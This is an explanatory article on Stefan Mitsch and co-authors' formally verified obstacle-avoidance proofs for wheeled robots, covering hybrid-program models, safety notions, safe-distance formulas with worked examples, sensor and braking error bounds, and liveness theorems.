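# Stefan Mitsch's proofs of safe obstacle avoidance for ground robots

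## What did Mitsch and his co-authors set out to prove, and with what tools?

Stefan Mitsch is a computer scientist who works on proofs about software-controlled machines. He and three co-authors proved that a wheeled robot never drives into an obstacle if it speeds up or chooses a new curve only when the nearest obstacle is far enough away, and otherwise brakes or stays put. They calculate the required distance with an exact formula that uses the robot's speed, acceleration, brakes and reaction time, and the top speed of anything else that moves nearby. They verified the result with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The proof is about a mathematical model of the robot, so the guarantee applies to a real robot only as far as it behaves like the model.

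The work appeared in two papers. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer (2013), in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*, treated robots among moving obstacles. They presented it in Berlin at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems. It has proofs of passive safety (no collision happens while the robot is moving) and of passive friendly safety (the robot also leaves a moving obstacle enough room to stop), and it shows that passive safety can survive errors in the robot's measured position and in its braking. David Vogelbacher joined for the longer journal version, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, which came out in the International Journal of Robotics Research. The additions are substantial:

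- a safety notion for robots that cannot see all around them, passive orientation safety
- a proof that allows for errors in measured speed
- liveness proofs, which establish that the robot can get somewhere as well as avoid crashing
- a runtime monitor, a check that compares the running robot's decisions with the verified model

Mitsch did this work at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He joined DePaul University in September 2023 and is an associate professor in its School of Computing, according to DePaul's page *Stefan Mitsch*.

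### Testing some runs, proving all of them

Engineers usually look for collisions by running the robot, or a simulation of it, many times. Each run tests only one combination of room, obstacle arrangement and software settings, such as a top speed of 2 m/s. Mitsch and colleagues point out in the 2017 paper that tests can expose a bug but cannot show that none is left. A proof covers every run that the model permits, usually infinitely many.

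But proof requires more precision than testing. A tester can require that the robot "not collide" without specifying whether a slow bump counts, while a theorem prover needs a formula. For stationary obstacles, the formula is that the distance between robot and obstacle always stays above zero. Neither proof nor simulation can establish that the model resembles the real robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore treat testing, simulation and proof as complements.

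The proofs use symbols for four quantities that a test would have to set to specific numbers. A is the robot's maximum acceleration, b its minimum braking power (a deceleration), V the maximum speed of any obstacle, and ε the longest time the robot can take to react, including sensor delay, computing time and the delay before the motors respond. One proof covers every value, provided that b and ε are above zero and A and V are not negative, so an engineer who fits tyres with less grip can put a smaller b into the formula without needing a new proof.

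This is also the simplest way to handle uncertainty. If the floor may be wet, b can be the braking power on a wet floor. If all nearby obstacles are currently slow, a smaller V lets the robot drive less conservatively. V can also be chosen statistically, for example from a range that contains most observed obstacle speeds, but then safety is guaranteed only with some probability.

### The algorithm they started from

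The verified controller takes its idea from the dynamic window approach, which Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1997), in *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, designed for robots with synchro-drive, where all the wheels steer together. A forward speed v and a turning rate ω together fix a circular arc, so choosing how to drive comes down to choosing a pair (v, ω). The algorithm first throws out every pair whose arc would not let the robot stop before the nearest obstacle. For the forward speed the condition is

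v ≤ √(2 · dist · b)

where dist is the distance to the nearest obstacle along that arc. (This is the school formula for stopping distance, v²/2b, turned round.) A similar condition limits the turning rate. The algorithm also drops pairs that the motors could not reach within a short interval, and what remains of the reachable speeds gives the method its name. It then scores the survivors. In the earlier conference version, Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996), in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, describe a score that combines progress towards the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle. Their robot RHINO drove safely this way at up to 95 cm/s in places with people about.

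A safety proof can leave out the scoring, because if every surviving candidate is safe, it doesn't matter which one scores highest. The result therefore also applies to a quite different path planner, as long as something checks its choices against the same conditions before the robot acts on them.

Mitsch and his co-authors changed two things. The first is the assumption, built into the speed limit above, that the robot reacts instantly. For a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² and has 1 m of free space ahead, the formula allows a speed of 2 m/s, at which the robot needs exactly that metre to stop. But if the brakes act a tenth of a second late, the robot has already covered 20 cm and hits the obstacle. The proofs include the reaction time ε and show how much extra distance the robot needs because of it.

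The other change in the new model is that the controller sets the acceleration, and the speed follows from it. The original method treats speed as constant between decisions and has it jump at each new one, but no physical robot can change speed instantly.

### What earlier proofs had left out

Täubig, Frese and colleagues had already done some verification of this algorithm in *Guaranteeing Functional Safety* (2012). They started from the legal requirement to show, for example by certification, that robots are safe when they share space with people. They used the theorem prover Isabelle to verify that a C program correctly implements the specification of the dynamic window algorithm. Mitsch and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that the step from the algorithm to the robot's actual motion rested on an informal pen-and-paper argument. They regarded the two efforts as complementary, since their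 own covered the concept and the earlier one covered the code.

The same year, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) presented the PassAvoid navigation scheme in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*. They argue that nobody can rule out every collision in an unknown place full of moving objects, so they guarantee only that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens, which is called passive safety. Mitsch and colleagues
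 point to a different gap in this work, which they say considered the dynamics of the robot's motion only through simulation.

Other related work had handled only part of the problem. Wu and How, also in 2012, analysed unpredictable obstacles but left out the robot's motion. Platzer and others had verified cars driving in straight lines and aircraft flying at constant speed. A ground robot in a corridor turns and changes speed at the same time, so the new proofs had to allow both.

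### The model of motion

The model treats the robot as a single point and enlarges the obstacles to compensate for its missing width. The point only drives forward, along circular arcs, and an arc with a very large radius approximates a straight line. It cannot move sideways, even though some real robots can, because the authors wanted results that also hold for vehicles that steer like a car. In general, the model understates the robot's abilities and overstates the danger from obstacles.

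Write p for the robot's position, s for its speed, a for its acceleration, r for the radius of its current arc and ω for its turning rate. A prime marks a rate of change over time. The obvious way to record which way the robot faces is an angle θ, but then the equations contain sin θ and cos θ, and no algorithm can decide every question of arithmetic that involves sines and cosines. So the model stores the direction as a vector d with two components, dx and dy, which play the parts of cos θ and sin θ. The motion becomes:

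```
p′  = s·d       the robot moves in direction d at speed s
s′  = a         its speed changes with the acceleration
dx′ = −ω·dy     its direction turns at the rate ω
dy′ = ω·dx
ω′  = a/r       the turning rate keeps step with the speed, so r·ω = s
```

Only sums, products and a quotient are left. This rewriting is exact, because the two equations for d give the derivatives of the cosine and sine of a turning angle. These equations also keep the length of d fixed at 1, because the rate of change of dx² + dy² is 2·dx·(−ω·dy) + 2·dy·(ω·dx), which is zero.

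Obstacles have far more freedom than the robot. They can move in any direction at any speed up to V, and they can reverse at full speed without slowing down first. Few real obstacles can do that, but a robot that is safe among such obstacles is also safe among more limited ones. The original dynamic window method covers the special case V = 0, where obstacles are stationary.

### The controller as a hybrid program

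A robot under software control is a hybrid system: it mixes discrete decisions by software with continuous physical motion. Mitsch and his co-authors write such systems as hybrid programs, a notation that puts differential equations alongside familiar programming steps. This is the robot's controller for stationary obstacles:

```
   a := −b
∪  ?(s = 0); a := 0; ω := 0
∪  a := A; ω := ∗; ?(−Ω ≤ ω ≤ Ω); r := ∗; o := (∗,∗); ?(r ≠ 0 ∧ r·ω = s ∧ safe)
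```

The sign ∪ means that the robot may follow any one of the three lines, and the program does not specify which. The sign := sets a value, := ∗ sets an arbitrary value, and a question mark introduces a test. A run that fails a test is discarded.

The top line has no test, so the robot may always brake fully. The middle line lets a stationary robot stay where it is. The bottom line is for driving. The robot chooses the maximum acceleration A, any turning rate up to a limit Ω, and the radius that fits, then goes ahead only if the condition "safe" holds. That condition compares the distance to the obstacle with the safe distance.

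The assignment o := (∗,∗) sets the obstacle's position to an arbitrary point. Real software would loop through its sensor readings to find the nearest obstacle. The model can omit this search because the proof must hold for every possible position o, including the nearest obstacle's.

The model repeatedly runs the controller and then lets the robot move according to the equations, any number of times. The movement has two limits. It lasts at most ε before the controller runs again; without this limit, the controller might never run again, so no proof could succeed. The speed also may not fall below zero, since brakes do not make a robot roll backwards. Because of this second limit, the model needs a separate line for standing still. Without that line, a stopped robot would have s = 0 and a = −b, and its speed would drop below zero at once, so no time could pass anywhere in the model. Mitsch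 and colleagues therefore describe the line as physics more than as a decision by the robot.

### How the proofs work

The statements to prove are formulas of differential dynamic logic, or dL, a logic that Platzer developed for hybrid programs. Its two central operators are the box and the diamond. If α is a hybrid program and φ a condition, the box formula [α]φ is true when every run of α ends in a state where φ holds. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩φ is true when at least one run does. Static safety, the guarantee for stationary obstacles, has the form

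start → [model] (distance > 0)

where "start" describes a robot that stands still, clear of the obstacle. A run may end at any moment, so the formula covers the whole journey and not just its last instant.

A robot that never moves can easily satisfy a requirement stated only with a box. Proving that a robot can reach a goal requires a diamond. The 2013 work on passive friendly safety already uses a diamond to require at least one run in which the obstacle stops in time.

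One of the three parts of a dL proof is finding invariants, conditions that stay true however the program runs. The model's loop can repeat any number of times, so the prover can't check each round separately. It needs an invariant that is true at the start, is true after a round whenever it was true before, and is strong enough to imply safety. For static safety, the invariant is that the robot can still brake to a halt before reaching the obstacle, which means the distance to it exceeds s²/2b.

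Another part is to break the program down until only its effects remain. In the simplest case, the claim that x equals 2 after the step x := 1 + 1 becomes the claim that 1 + 1 = 2. A choice between lines requires one proof per line, so the controller above gives three smaller problems. If the robot is standing still, nothing changes. Under full braking, the stopping distance s²/(2b) shrinks at the rate s, while the gap to a stationary obstacle can close no faster than s, so a robot that had room to stop still has it. Driving is the hard case, and the condition "safe" has to be strict enough to preserve the invariant even if the robot accelerates for the full reaction time.

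The prover also has to reason about the curved motion without solving the equations for it. It uses invariants of the differential equations, such as the fact that d keeps length 1. Another invariant confines the robot to a square around its last position, with a half-width equal to the distance driven since then. This holds on any curve because the robot can't end up farther away than the distance it drove. The square is larger than necessary on tight curves, where the robot stays close to where it began.

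At the end, only real arithmetic remains, in the form of inequalities between expressions in s, b, A, ε and the other symbols. A procedure called quantifier elimination can always decide these in principle, but the computation required increases steeply as formulas grow, so Mitsch and his co-authors sometimes had to reduce the number of variables by hand first.

In 2013 they used the prover KeYmaera, which carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically, while they supplied the invariants and did some simplifying. For the 2017 paper they moved to its successor, KeYmaera X, in which a small core of code checks every step, leaving less software to trust. They still used KeYmaera for one theorem, about arbitrarily many separate obstacles, because KeYmaera X did not yet support the extended logic that theorem needs.

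The hand-written part of these proofs is short. For static safety, Mitsch and colleagues wrote a 12-line script, which KeYmaera X expanded into 30,355 elementary steps in 89 seconds, including 74 seconds of quantifier elimination. The proof of passive orientation safety took 15 lines, 173,989 steps and almost 17 minutes.

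## What counts as a safe robot, and how far from obstacles must it stay?

Requiring the distance between robot and obstacle to stay above zero works only if the obstacles keep still. If another vehicle drives into a robot parked in a corner, no controller could have prevented the collision, so the requirement is false for freely moving obstacles and can't be proved. In 2013, Mitsch and colleagues chose to weaken the requirement rather than assume that other traffic behaves well. They let obstacles move however they like, up to a top speed V, and required only that the robot never be to blame for a collision.

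Each of the four safety notions divides the blame for a collision differently. Mitsch and his co-authors credit passive safety and passive friendly safety to Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, who were designing a navigation system for vehicles in city traffic and published *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* in 2009. Mitsch and his co-authors added passive orientation safety themselves in 2017.

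### Static safety

If nothing else moves, the robot is at fault for every collision. With p for the robot's position, o for the nearest point of the obstacle, and double bars for distance, the condition is

```
‖p − o‖ > 0
```

To find the safe distance, Mitsch and colleagues imagine the robot driving straight at the obstacle. Braking from speed s at deceleration b takes s/b seconds and covers s²/(2b) metres, the distance the dynamic window approach already allowed for.

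The rest comes from the reaction time. In the worst case the robot has just decided to accelerate and cannot reconsider for ε seconds. It covers εs + Aε²/2 metres in that time. It has also gained speed, Aε, and braking that extra speed away takes another (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εs) metres. Added up, the safe distance is

```
s²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(Aε²/2 + εs)
```

A robot that travels at 1 m/s, can speed up and brake at 1 m/s², and reacts within 0.05 s needs about 0.60 m to stop (0.6025 m before rounding). Braking from 1 m/s takes 0.50 m. The reaction delay adds about 0.10 m, because the robot travels 0.05 m before it reacts and needs another 0.05 m to lose the speed it gains in that time.

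The controller measures this distance as the larger of the gaps along the x and y axes, which simplifies the arithmetic in the proof. This is safe because the larger gap is never more than the straight-line distance, but it makes the robot more cautious about obstacles that lie diagonally to the axes. At 45 degrees, the example robot must keep a straight-line distance of 0.85 m.

### The static proof, step by step

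The loop invariant is that the gap exceeds s²/(2b). It holds at the start because the robot is standing still, clear of the obstacle. The proof must then show that one round of deciding and driving preserves it.

The robot may follow any arc during that round, but the proof doesn't depend on the arc's shape because it bounds the robot's movement with a square around its last position. The robot stays inside this square because its direction vector d keeps length 1, so neither of its coordinates can change faster than the robot moves.

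Full braking preserves the invariant, because the gap closes no faster than the stopping distance shrinks. If the robot instead accelerates from speed s, its speed after t seconds is s + At, and it has driven st + At²/2 metres. To preserve the invariant, the gap at the moment of decision must have exceeded

```
st + At²/2 + (s + At)²/(2b)
```

This expression grows with t, so we only need to check the longest possible time, t = ε. Multiplied out, the expression is then exactly the safe distance. From a gap of 0.6025 m, the example robot drives 0.05125 m while accelerating, which leaves 0.55125 m, exactly the distance it needs to stop from its new speed of 1.05 m/s. Because the controller requires strictly more than the safe distance, a little room always remains.

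### Passive safety

With moving obstacles, the condition applies only while the robot drives:

```
s ≠ 0  →  ‖p − o‖ > 0
```

The robot is to blame for any collision that happens while it is moving, but if it has already stopped, whoever runs into it is to blame. It must therefore stop before any collision. If everything on the floor followed this rule, there would be no collisions, since a collision needs at least one moving party. If some obstacles are careless or malicious, the robot will have stopped before they hit it, so it adds no speed of its own to the impact. The only assumption about obstacles is that the robot knows their top speed V.

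The safe distance grows by as far as an obstacle can travel before the robot has stopped. Stopping takes ε seconds of reaction and then (s + Aε)/b seconds of braking, and in the worst case the obstacle heads straight for the robot at full speed all that time. This adds

```
V·s/b + (A/b + 1)·εV
```

The example robot takes 1.10 s to stop. If obstacles can also move at up to 1 m/s, one can cover 1.10 m in that time, which raises the safe distance from 0.60 m to 1.70 m.

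The table of passive-safety distances in the authors' copy of the 2017 article gives a different figure for this robot, 0.61 m. All five distances in that table match those in the table for static safety, and the earlier preprint by Mitsch and colleagues has the same five figures. They are a misprint, because the formula printed beside them gives 1.70 m. The table also limits the same robot to 0.77 m/s when 1.25 m is free, which cannot be right if 0.61 m is enough at 1 m/s.

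The proof needs few changes. In the new invariant, a moving robot has a gap of more than s²/(2b) + Vs/b, which leaves room for the obstacle to approach while the robot brakes. The obstacle stays within a second bounding square, of half-width tV. In this first model, the obstacle can change its velocity only when the robot makes a decision. Mitsch and colleagues later let obstacles change course at any moment between the robot's decisions, and the safe distance stayed the same.

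These distances are often larger than necessary. The basic controller can only accelerate fully or brake fully, so below 1.70 m the example robot must brake fully even if coasting would be safe. The authors also proved passive safety for a refined version in which the robot may choose any acceleration a between −b and A, and the formula uses a in place of A. The example robot may then coast if it is more than 1.60 m from the obstacle. A separate formula covers braking that stops the robot before its next decision.

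The bounding square can also overstate how far a robot gets on a tight curve. A robot circling at 4 m/s with a radius of 1/π m goes round twice in one second but is never more than 0.64 m from where it started. If its reaction time is one second, the square still counts the full 4 m it drives. The supplement to the 2017 paper has a proof for an alternative test, which compares the obstacle's distance from the circle with how far the obstacle can move before the robot stops. A robot can use this test only if its sensors cover all directions.

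### Passive friendly safety

A passively safe robot can still pull out in front of a fast vehicle and stop abruptly. If the vehicle hits it, the vehicle is to blame, even though its driver had no way to avoid the crash. In 2013 Mitsch and colleagues called this going "kamikaze".

Friendly safety rules it out by making the robot leave the obstacle enough room to stop. The robot now has to know two more things about obstacles, their minimum braking power b_o and their longest reaction time τ. An obstacle at top speed travels τV metres before it reacts and V²/(2b_o) metres while it brakes, so the condition is

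```
s ≠ 0  →  ‖p − o‖ > V²/(2b_o) + τV
```

and the safe distance is the one for passive safety plus these two terms. If obstacles brake at 1 m/s² and react within half a second, each term is 0.50 m, and the example robot must keep 2.70 m away. The rule applies even to a robot that has not moved yet. A robot that starts out parked just in front of an oncoming obstacle is passively safe, but the friendly guarantee does not cover it, because the obstacle may already be too close to stop.

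In return, no collisions happen as long as every obstacle, even one that comes round a corner without looking, tries to stop once it sees the robot. If a collision happens because an obstacle could have stopped but didn't, the obstacle is at fault.

A separate proof must show that the obstacle can stop in the room the robot leaves it. The proof is of a diamond formula, which is true if at least one run brings the obstacle to rest without touching the robot. This would be trivial for the obstacle in the passive-safety model, which can stop instantly, so Mitsch and colleagues use a second model in which the obstacle controls its acceleration and its speed changes gradually. The 2013 version lets this obstacle turn, but the 2017 version requires it to keep its direction, because a robot that forces other cars to change lanes at a junction would not count as friendly.

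The proof counts down from a number n of rounds, each up to τ seconds long, in which braking at b_o would bring the speed v to zero: v − nτb_o ≤ 0. Each round of braking reduces n by one. An obstacle at 1 m/s with the values above needs two rounds. Throughout, the gap has to stay larger than v²/(2b_o). This is the static invariant with the roles swapped, since the obstacle is now braking towards a stationary robot.

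The printed obstacle model doesn't limit how hard the obstacle can brake. It restricts acceleration only by requiring that the obstacle not exceed V before its next decision. Taken literally, an obstacle with arbitrarily strong brakes could satisfy the formula by stopping almost at once, which is the kind of trivial solution the authors wanted to exclude. The 2013 paper and the preprint omit the limit too. The value b_o appears only in the required distance and in the countdown used in the proof. The omission probably doesn't affect the conclusion, because the countdown describes a run with braking at b_o, and a real obstacle with such brakes can follow it. But this assurance comes from the proof, not from the theorem as printed.

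### Passive orientation safety

The other complaint about passive safety is that it applies to obstacles in every direction. If something follows the example robot 1 m behind, it is inside the required 1.70 m, so the robot has to brake even though driving on would increase the distance. That may be sensible among pedestrians, but it isn't on a road with lanes, and a robot without rear sensors could not obey the rule anyway.

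Orientation safety makes the robot responsible only for what it could see when it chose its curve. Let γ be the angle that its sensors cover, half to each side of straight ahead, and β the angle through which it has turned since choosing the curve. The condition becomes

```
s ≠ 0  →  ‖p − o‖ > 0  or  (the obstacle was not visible, and |β| < γ)
```

If an obstacle comes from outside the field of view and hits the robot, the obstacle is to blame, provided the robot was still inside the area it had seen. For visible obstacles, the safe distance is still 1.70 m, and the assumption about their top speed is also unchanged.

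The proviso adds a second test, because an obstacle might be sitting just beyond the edge of the visible area. The robot must be able to stop before it gets there. On a circle, the straight line from the starting point to the robot's current position turns away from the starting direction half as fast as the robot itself turns. The robot therefore leaves a field of view of angle γ when it has turned through γ, after driving γ|r| metres on a curve of radius r. The test is

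```
γ|r| > s²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)·(Aε²/2 + εs)
```

with γ in radians. The right-hand side is the static safe distance, with the edge of the visible area in place of the obstacle. If the example robot sees 90 degrees, it needs 0.60 m of visible arc and may not choose a radius below 0.38 m at this speed. With 180 degrees the limit falls to 0.19 m. The test has no term for how far the sensors reach, only for how wide they see.

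This guarantee is weaker than passive safety, and how well it protects against collisions depends on what everyone else can see. Two robots that drive side by side and only look straight ahead can both satisfy it and still collide where their paths cross. Collisions are impossible if all parties can see the 180 degrees in front of them, or if they can see lane markings that keep their paths apart.

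The proof's invariant now requires that either the obstacle is far enough away, or it was invisible and the rest of the visible arc, |r|γ − |r||β|, is longer than s²/(2b). KeYmaera X also has to track β, using the fact that the angle turned equals the distance driven divided by the radius. For visible obstacles, too, the printed invariant requires a distance of only s²/(2b). That can't be the whole condition, because an approaching obstacle would violate it while the robot brakes. The term Vs/b from passive safety is presumably missing.

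### What the proofs cost

The 2017 figures, from a 2.4 GHz laptop-class processor with 16 GB of memory, allow a comparison of the four notions:

| Notion | Safe distance for the example robot | Lines of user guidance | Elementary proof steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.60 m | 12 | 30,355 | 89 |
| Passive | 1.70 m | 12 | 51,956 | 268 |
| Passive friendly | 2.70 m | 45 | 68,620 | 407 |
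| Passive orientation | 1.70 m to visible obstacles, 0.60 m of visible arc | 15 | 173,989 | 1,006 |

The human effort and computing time needed for these proofs do not rise together. Friendly safety took the most guidance because it needs the extra proof about the obstacle. Orientation safety needed only three more lines than passive safety, but checking it took nearly four times as long. Quantifier elimination accounted for 934 of the 1,006 seconds.

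## Does the guarantee survive faulty sensing and braking, and can the robot still reach its goal?

The safe distances so far assume that the robot knows its position and speed exactly and brakes as hard as the controller commands. On a real robot, the position estimate is off by some centimetres and the wheels slip. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved passive safety again, allowing position, speed and braking each to be wrong by a limited amount. They give each error a known maximum but no probabilities, so the proof has to hold for every error up to that maximum, at every moment.

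### Errors in position, braking and speed

For position, the model takes a measurement p̂ before each decision:

```
p̂ := (∗,∗); ?(‖p̂ − p‖ ≤ Δp)
```

The controller uses only the measured position p̂, while the robot moves from its true position p. An obstacle may be up to Δp closer than it seems, so the safe distance grows by Δp. The error doesn't build up, because each decision uses a new measurement with the same error bound. With an error of up to 10 cm, the example robot needs a safe distance of 1.80 m instead of 1.70 m.

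Braking errors increase the distance the robot must keep from an obstacle much more than sensing errors do. The model multiplies the controller's chosen acceleration by a factor between Δa and 1, which can change from round to round. In the worst case, the robot speeds up at full power on a dry floor and then has to brake on a wet one. The formula therefore keeps A but replaces b with bΔa throughout. If braking may fall to half its strength, the example robot needs 3.30 m, because it takes about twice as long to stop and the obstacle keeps approaching during that time.

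Putting b = 0.5 into the original formula gives the same 3.30 m. But in the original model the brakes always deliver exactly b, and the new theorem shows that the distance is also enough for brakes that vary between half and full strength. Δa has to be above zero, so the theorem doesn't cover brakes that fail completely.

The controller reads a speed ŝ that may differ from the true speed by up to Δs, so it calculates with the highest possible speed, ŝ + Δs. At a reading of 1 m/s and an error of up to 0.1 m/s, the robot needs 1.92 m. If the robot is driving at 1 m/s but the sensor shows 1.1 m/s, the controller calculates with 1.2 m/s and requires 2.14 m.

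Each of these theorems allows one kind of error and treats everything else as exact, although a real robot has all three kinds at once. Neither paper proves a formula that combines them. The natural guess at one gives 3.83 m for the example robot. The models also assume perfect steering, but this should matter little for passive safety because the square around the robot contains every curve of the same length.

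### Errors that the intervals leave out

An interval can account for error in a measurement, but it can't represent a measurement that is missing altogether. If the robot's camera fails to detect a glass door, the controller has no distance to test, and the proof does not apply. A false alarm only delays the robot. The summary table in the preprint by Mitsch and colleagues includes a formula for "intermittent sensor failure" without a corresponding model, and the journal version omits that row.

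*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) models a robot that uses a neural network to predict whether it is about to collide. The model assigns a probability to each kind of right and wrong prediction, including missing a real danger. The robot must have at least a 90% probability of finishing without a collision. This is far weaker than a guarantee that it never collides, but it accounts for missed dangers, which the interval models cannot represent.

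Errors can also exceed their bounds, especially if the bounds come from statistics. Mitsch and colleagues give the example of bounding obstacle speeds by their 2σ interval, which contains about 95% of the speeds if they follow a bell curve. With such a bound, safety is guaranteed only with some probability, which neither paper calculates.

Suppose that position errors follow a bell curve and that Δp equals 2σ. A single reading then stays within the bound with probability 0.9545. The example robot takes 20 readings a second. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the bound in a given second is 1 − 0.9545²⁰, or about 61%.

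A reading with an error larger than Δp violates the proof's assumption, but a collision also requires that the error be in a dangerous direction, that the obstacle be barely far enough away at that moment, and that it keep approaching at close to full speed. The probability of staying safe for one second is therefore at least 39% and probably far higher. The remark in the papers is correct, but it guarantees very little when Δp is 2σ. To keep the chance of any excessive error below 1% over an hour, Δp would have to be about 5.3σ, and sensor errors rarely follow a bell curve that far out. They are also rarely independent, since a position estimate that is wrong now is likely to be wrong a twentieth of a second later.

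The problem is less severe for obstacle speeds, because a pedestrian doesn't pick a new speed at random 20 times a second. About 2.3% of obstacles would be faster than the upper 2σ limit. If the robot meets 20 obstacles, there is a 37% chance that at least one exceeds that limit.

Other researchers build the probabilities into the planner. The pipeline in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) accounts for localisation errors and uncertainty about other road users' future movements when it computes which region is safe to enter. It had no collisions in 100 simulated trials, while a deterministic planner collided in 36% of them, and it also ran on small ground robots. Still, 100 trials without a collision can't exclude a collision rate of up to about 3% (at 95% confidence). Mitsch and Platzer's *Verified Runtime Model Validation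 for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) develops monitors that allow for sensor and actuator errors and switch to a fallback controller if an assumption fails while the robot is driving.

### Obstacles that act at any time, and in any number

Two further theorems remove simplifications about the obstacles. To let an obstacle act between the robot's decisions, the refined model puts it into an inner loop:

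```
( robot decides; t := 0; ( obstacle picks a velocity; both move )∗ )∗
```

The robot's next decision still comes after ε seconds at the latest, however often the obstacle changes course in the meantime. This doesn't increase the safe distance, because a zigzagging obstacle gets no farther than one that drives straight. The proof took 42 lines of guidance instead of 12, since the inner loop needs an invariant of its own. (As printed, the motion step also resets the clock t, which would let a restless obstacle postpone the robot's next decision for ever. The text says otherwise, so this is presumably a slip.)

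The basic model also has only one top speed V for all obstacles, so the robot must treat even a wall as if it could move at up to V. Theorem 10 in the 2017 paper gives every obstacle i its own position, velocity and top speed V(i), and the robot has to keep the safe distance from each one. This is the one theorem proved only in the older KeYmaera, because it needs an extension of dL that can express "for all obstacles".

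### Are the rules too cautious?

A robot that has to crawl gets little benefit from a proof. The safe-distance formulas also give the highest speed at which the robot may still accelerate, for a given distance to the nearest obstacle. Mitsch and colleagues use 1.25 m for a corridor and 0.25 m for a door. These are the recalculated speeds in m/s, rounded down:

| Robot and obstacles | Corridor, static | Corridor, moving | Door, static | Door, moving |
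|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = b = V = 1, ε = 0.05 | 1.48 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Brakes twice as strong (b = 2) | 2.08 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| A = b = V = 2, ε = 0.1 | 1.85 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0 |

(The 2017 paper prints 0.4 instead of 1.30, apparently because two rows changed places.)

Mitsch and his coauthors consider their method suitable for driving indoors at reasonable speeds. That is fair for static obstacles, but 12 cm/s through a door is very slow. The robot in the bottom row can't start moving at all, because an obstacle at 2 m/s could travel 0.40 m in the time the robot would take to set off and stop again.

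The safety test can use the acceleration the robot chooses instead of the maximum. This spares passengers a lot of emergency braking but adds little speed. If the example robot holds its speed, it may drive at 0.82 m/s in the corridor and 0.17 m/s through the door. Most of the required distance allows for the obstacle's approach while the robot brakes, and gentler acceleration doesn't change that. The test needs a separate formula for cases where the robot brakes to a stop before its next decision. Otherwise, the calculation would let the robot roll backwards after stopping and could miss a collision on the way.

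The other reply is to measure the obstacle's distance from the robot's curve, which helps most on tight circles. With c for the centre of the circle, the test is

```
| |r| − ‖o − c‖ |  >  V·(ε + (s + aε)/b)
```

The left side is the obstacle's distance from the circle, and the right side is how far the obstacle can move before the robot has stopped. At 1 m/s and full acceleration, the example robot needs 1.10 m. It may therefore drive in a circle of radius 1.2 m around an obstacle, which the 1.70 m rule forbids.

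For static obstacles V is zero, and so is the required distance. The robot may then pass a door frame at any speed, as long as its circle doesn't touch the frame enlarged by the robot's width. But the robot must follow the circle exactly, so a steering error that the bounding square allows for could cause a collision. The test also works badly for a slow robot on a wide circle with an obstacle close to its path. The verified controller therefore accepts a curve if it passes either test.

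Giving each obstacle its own top speed also helps. If the corridor walls have V = 0, the example robot may drive at 1.48 m/s instead of 0.77 m/s, as long as anyone who walks at up to 1 m/s is more than 2.83 m away. In 2013 Mitsch and colleagues also suggested modelling specific obstacles, such as pedestrians, that behave less extremely than an obstacle that can reverse at full speed.

### Reaching a waypoint

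None of these safety theorems guarantees that the robot makes progress. Mitsch and colleagues think that a safety proof combined with ordinary tests of progress is often enough in practice, but they also wanted to find conditions under which they could prove progress. Such a proof has to restrict the obstacles, because an unrestricted obstacle could block the robot's path, wait for the robot to plan another, and then block that too.

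They began with a straight lane without obstacles, where the robot already faces its goal. The goal is a region from g − Δg to g + Δg, and the theorem has two parts:

```
⟨model⟩(g − Δg < p)   and   [model](p < g + Δg)
```

At least one run gets the robot into the region, and no run takes it past the far end. Near the goal the robot has to respect an approach speed Vg that is low enough for it to stop inside:

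```
Vg·ε + Vg²/(2b) < 2Δg
```

At an approach speed of 0.5 m/s, the example robot needs a goal region longer than 0.15 m. If the region is too short, the robot must either stay put or overshoot. The proof counts the number of rounds, n, that the robot would need to reach the region at its current speed, and shows that driving for one more round can reduce n by one.

Because the theorem uses a diamond modality, it shows only that the robot can reach its goal under the controller's rules, not that it will. The controller is always allowed to brake, so in one possible run the robot stands still forever.

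### Arriving before a deadline

A stronger version covers all runs. It takes away some of the robot's freedom to brake and sets a deadline that allows time to reach the approach speed, drive to the region, stop and react:

```
T > (Vg − s)/A + (g − Δg − p)/Vg + Vg/b + ε
```

If the example robot starts from rest 5 m before the region and approaches at 0.5 m/s, the deadline must be more than 11.05 s away. When it expires, the robot must be standing in the region.

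However, the printed controller for this theorem is missing a speed limit. Far from the goal, the robot has to accelerate fully, even beyond Vg, and the example robot would reach about 2.2 m/s over those 5 m. Near the goal, it may choose only accelerations that bring it down to Vg within one reaction time, but its brakes can't slow it that quickly from 2.2 m/s. The model discards such runs, and if no run lasts until the deadline, a claim about all runs is trivially true. Mitsch and colleagues added a diamond formula to ensure that a suitable run exists, but the starting state already satisfies it because the deadline has not yet passed. The invariant printed with the proof keeps the speed at or below Vg, so the model they verified presumably had that limit.

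### Crossing an intersection

In the other scenario, the robot and an obstacle drive along separate straight roads that cross. The robot may choose any acceleration once either has passed the crossing. Before that, it may keep going if it will certainly pass in front of the obstacle or behind it, and otherwise it follows the passive-safety rule.

A robot 4 m from the crossing and moving at 1 m/s needs 4 s to reach it. An obstacle that also moves at 1 m/s and can accelerate at 1 m/s² could cover 12 m in that time, so the robot may go first only if the obstacle is more than 12 m from the crossing. If the obstacle never drives slower than 0.5 m/s, it covers at least 2 m in those 4 s. The robot may then hold its speed and pass behind the obstacle if the obstacle is less than 2 m from the crossing.

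The theorem states that the robot and the obstacle never occupy the crossing at the same time, and that at least one run takes the robot across. This was the most laborious KeYmaera X proof the authors report, with 234 lines of guidance. In the first phase of the proof, the robot waits until the obstacle has passed. In the second, it accelerates for one round and drives on at no less than the speed it has gained.

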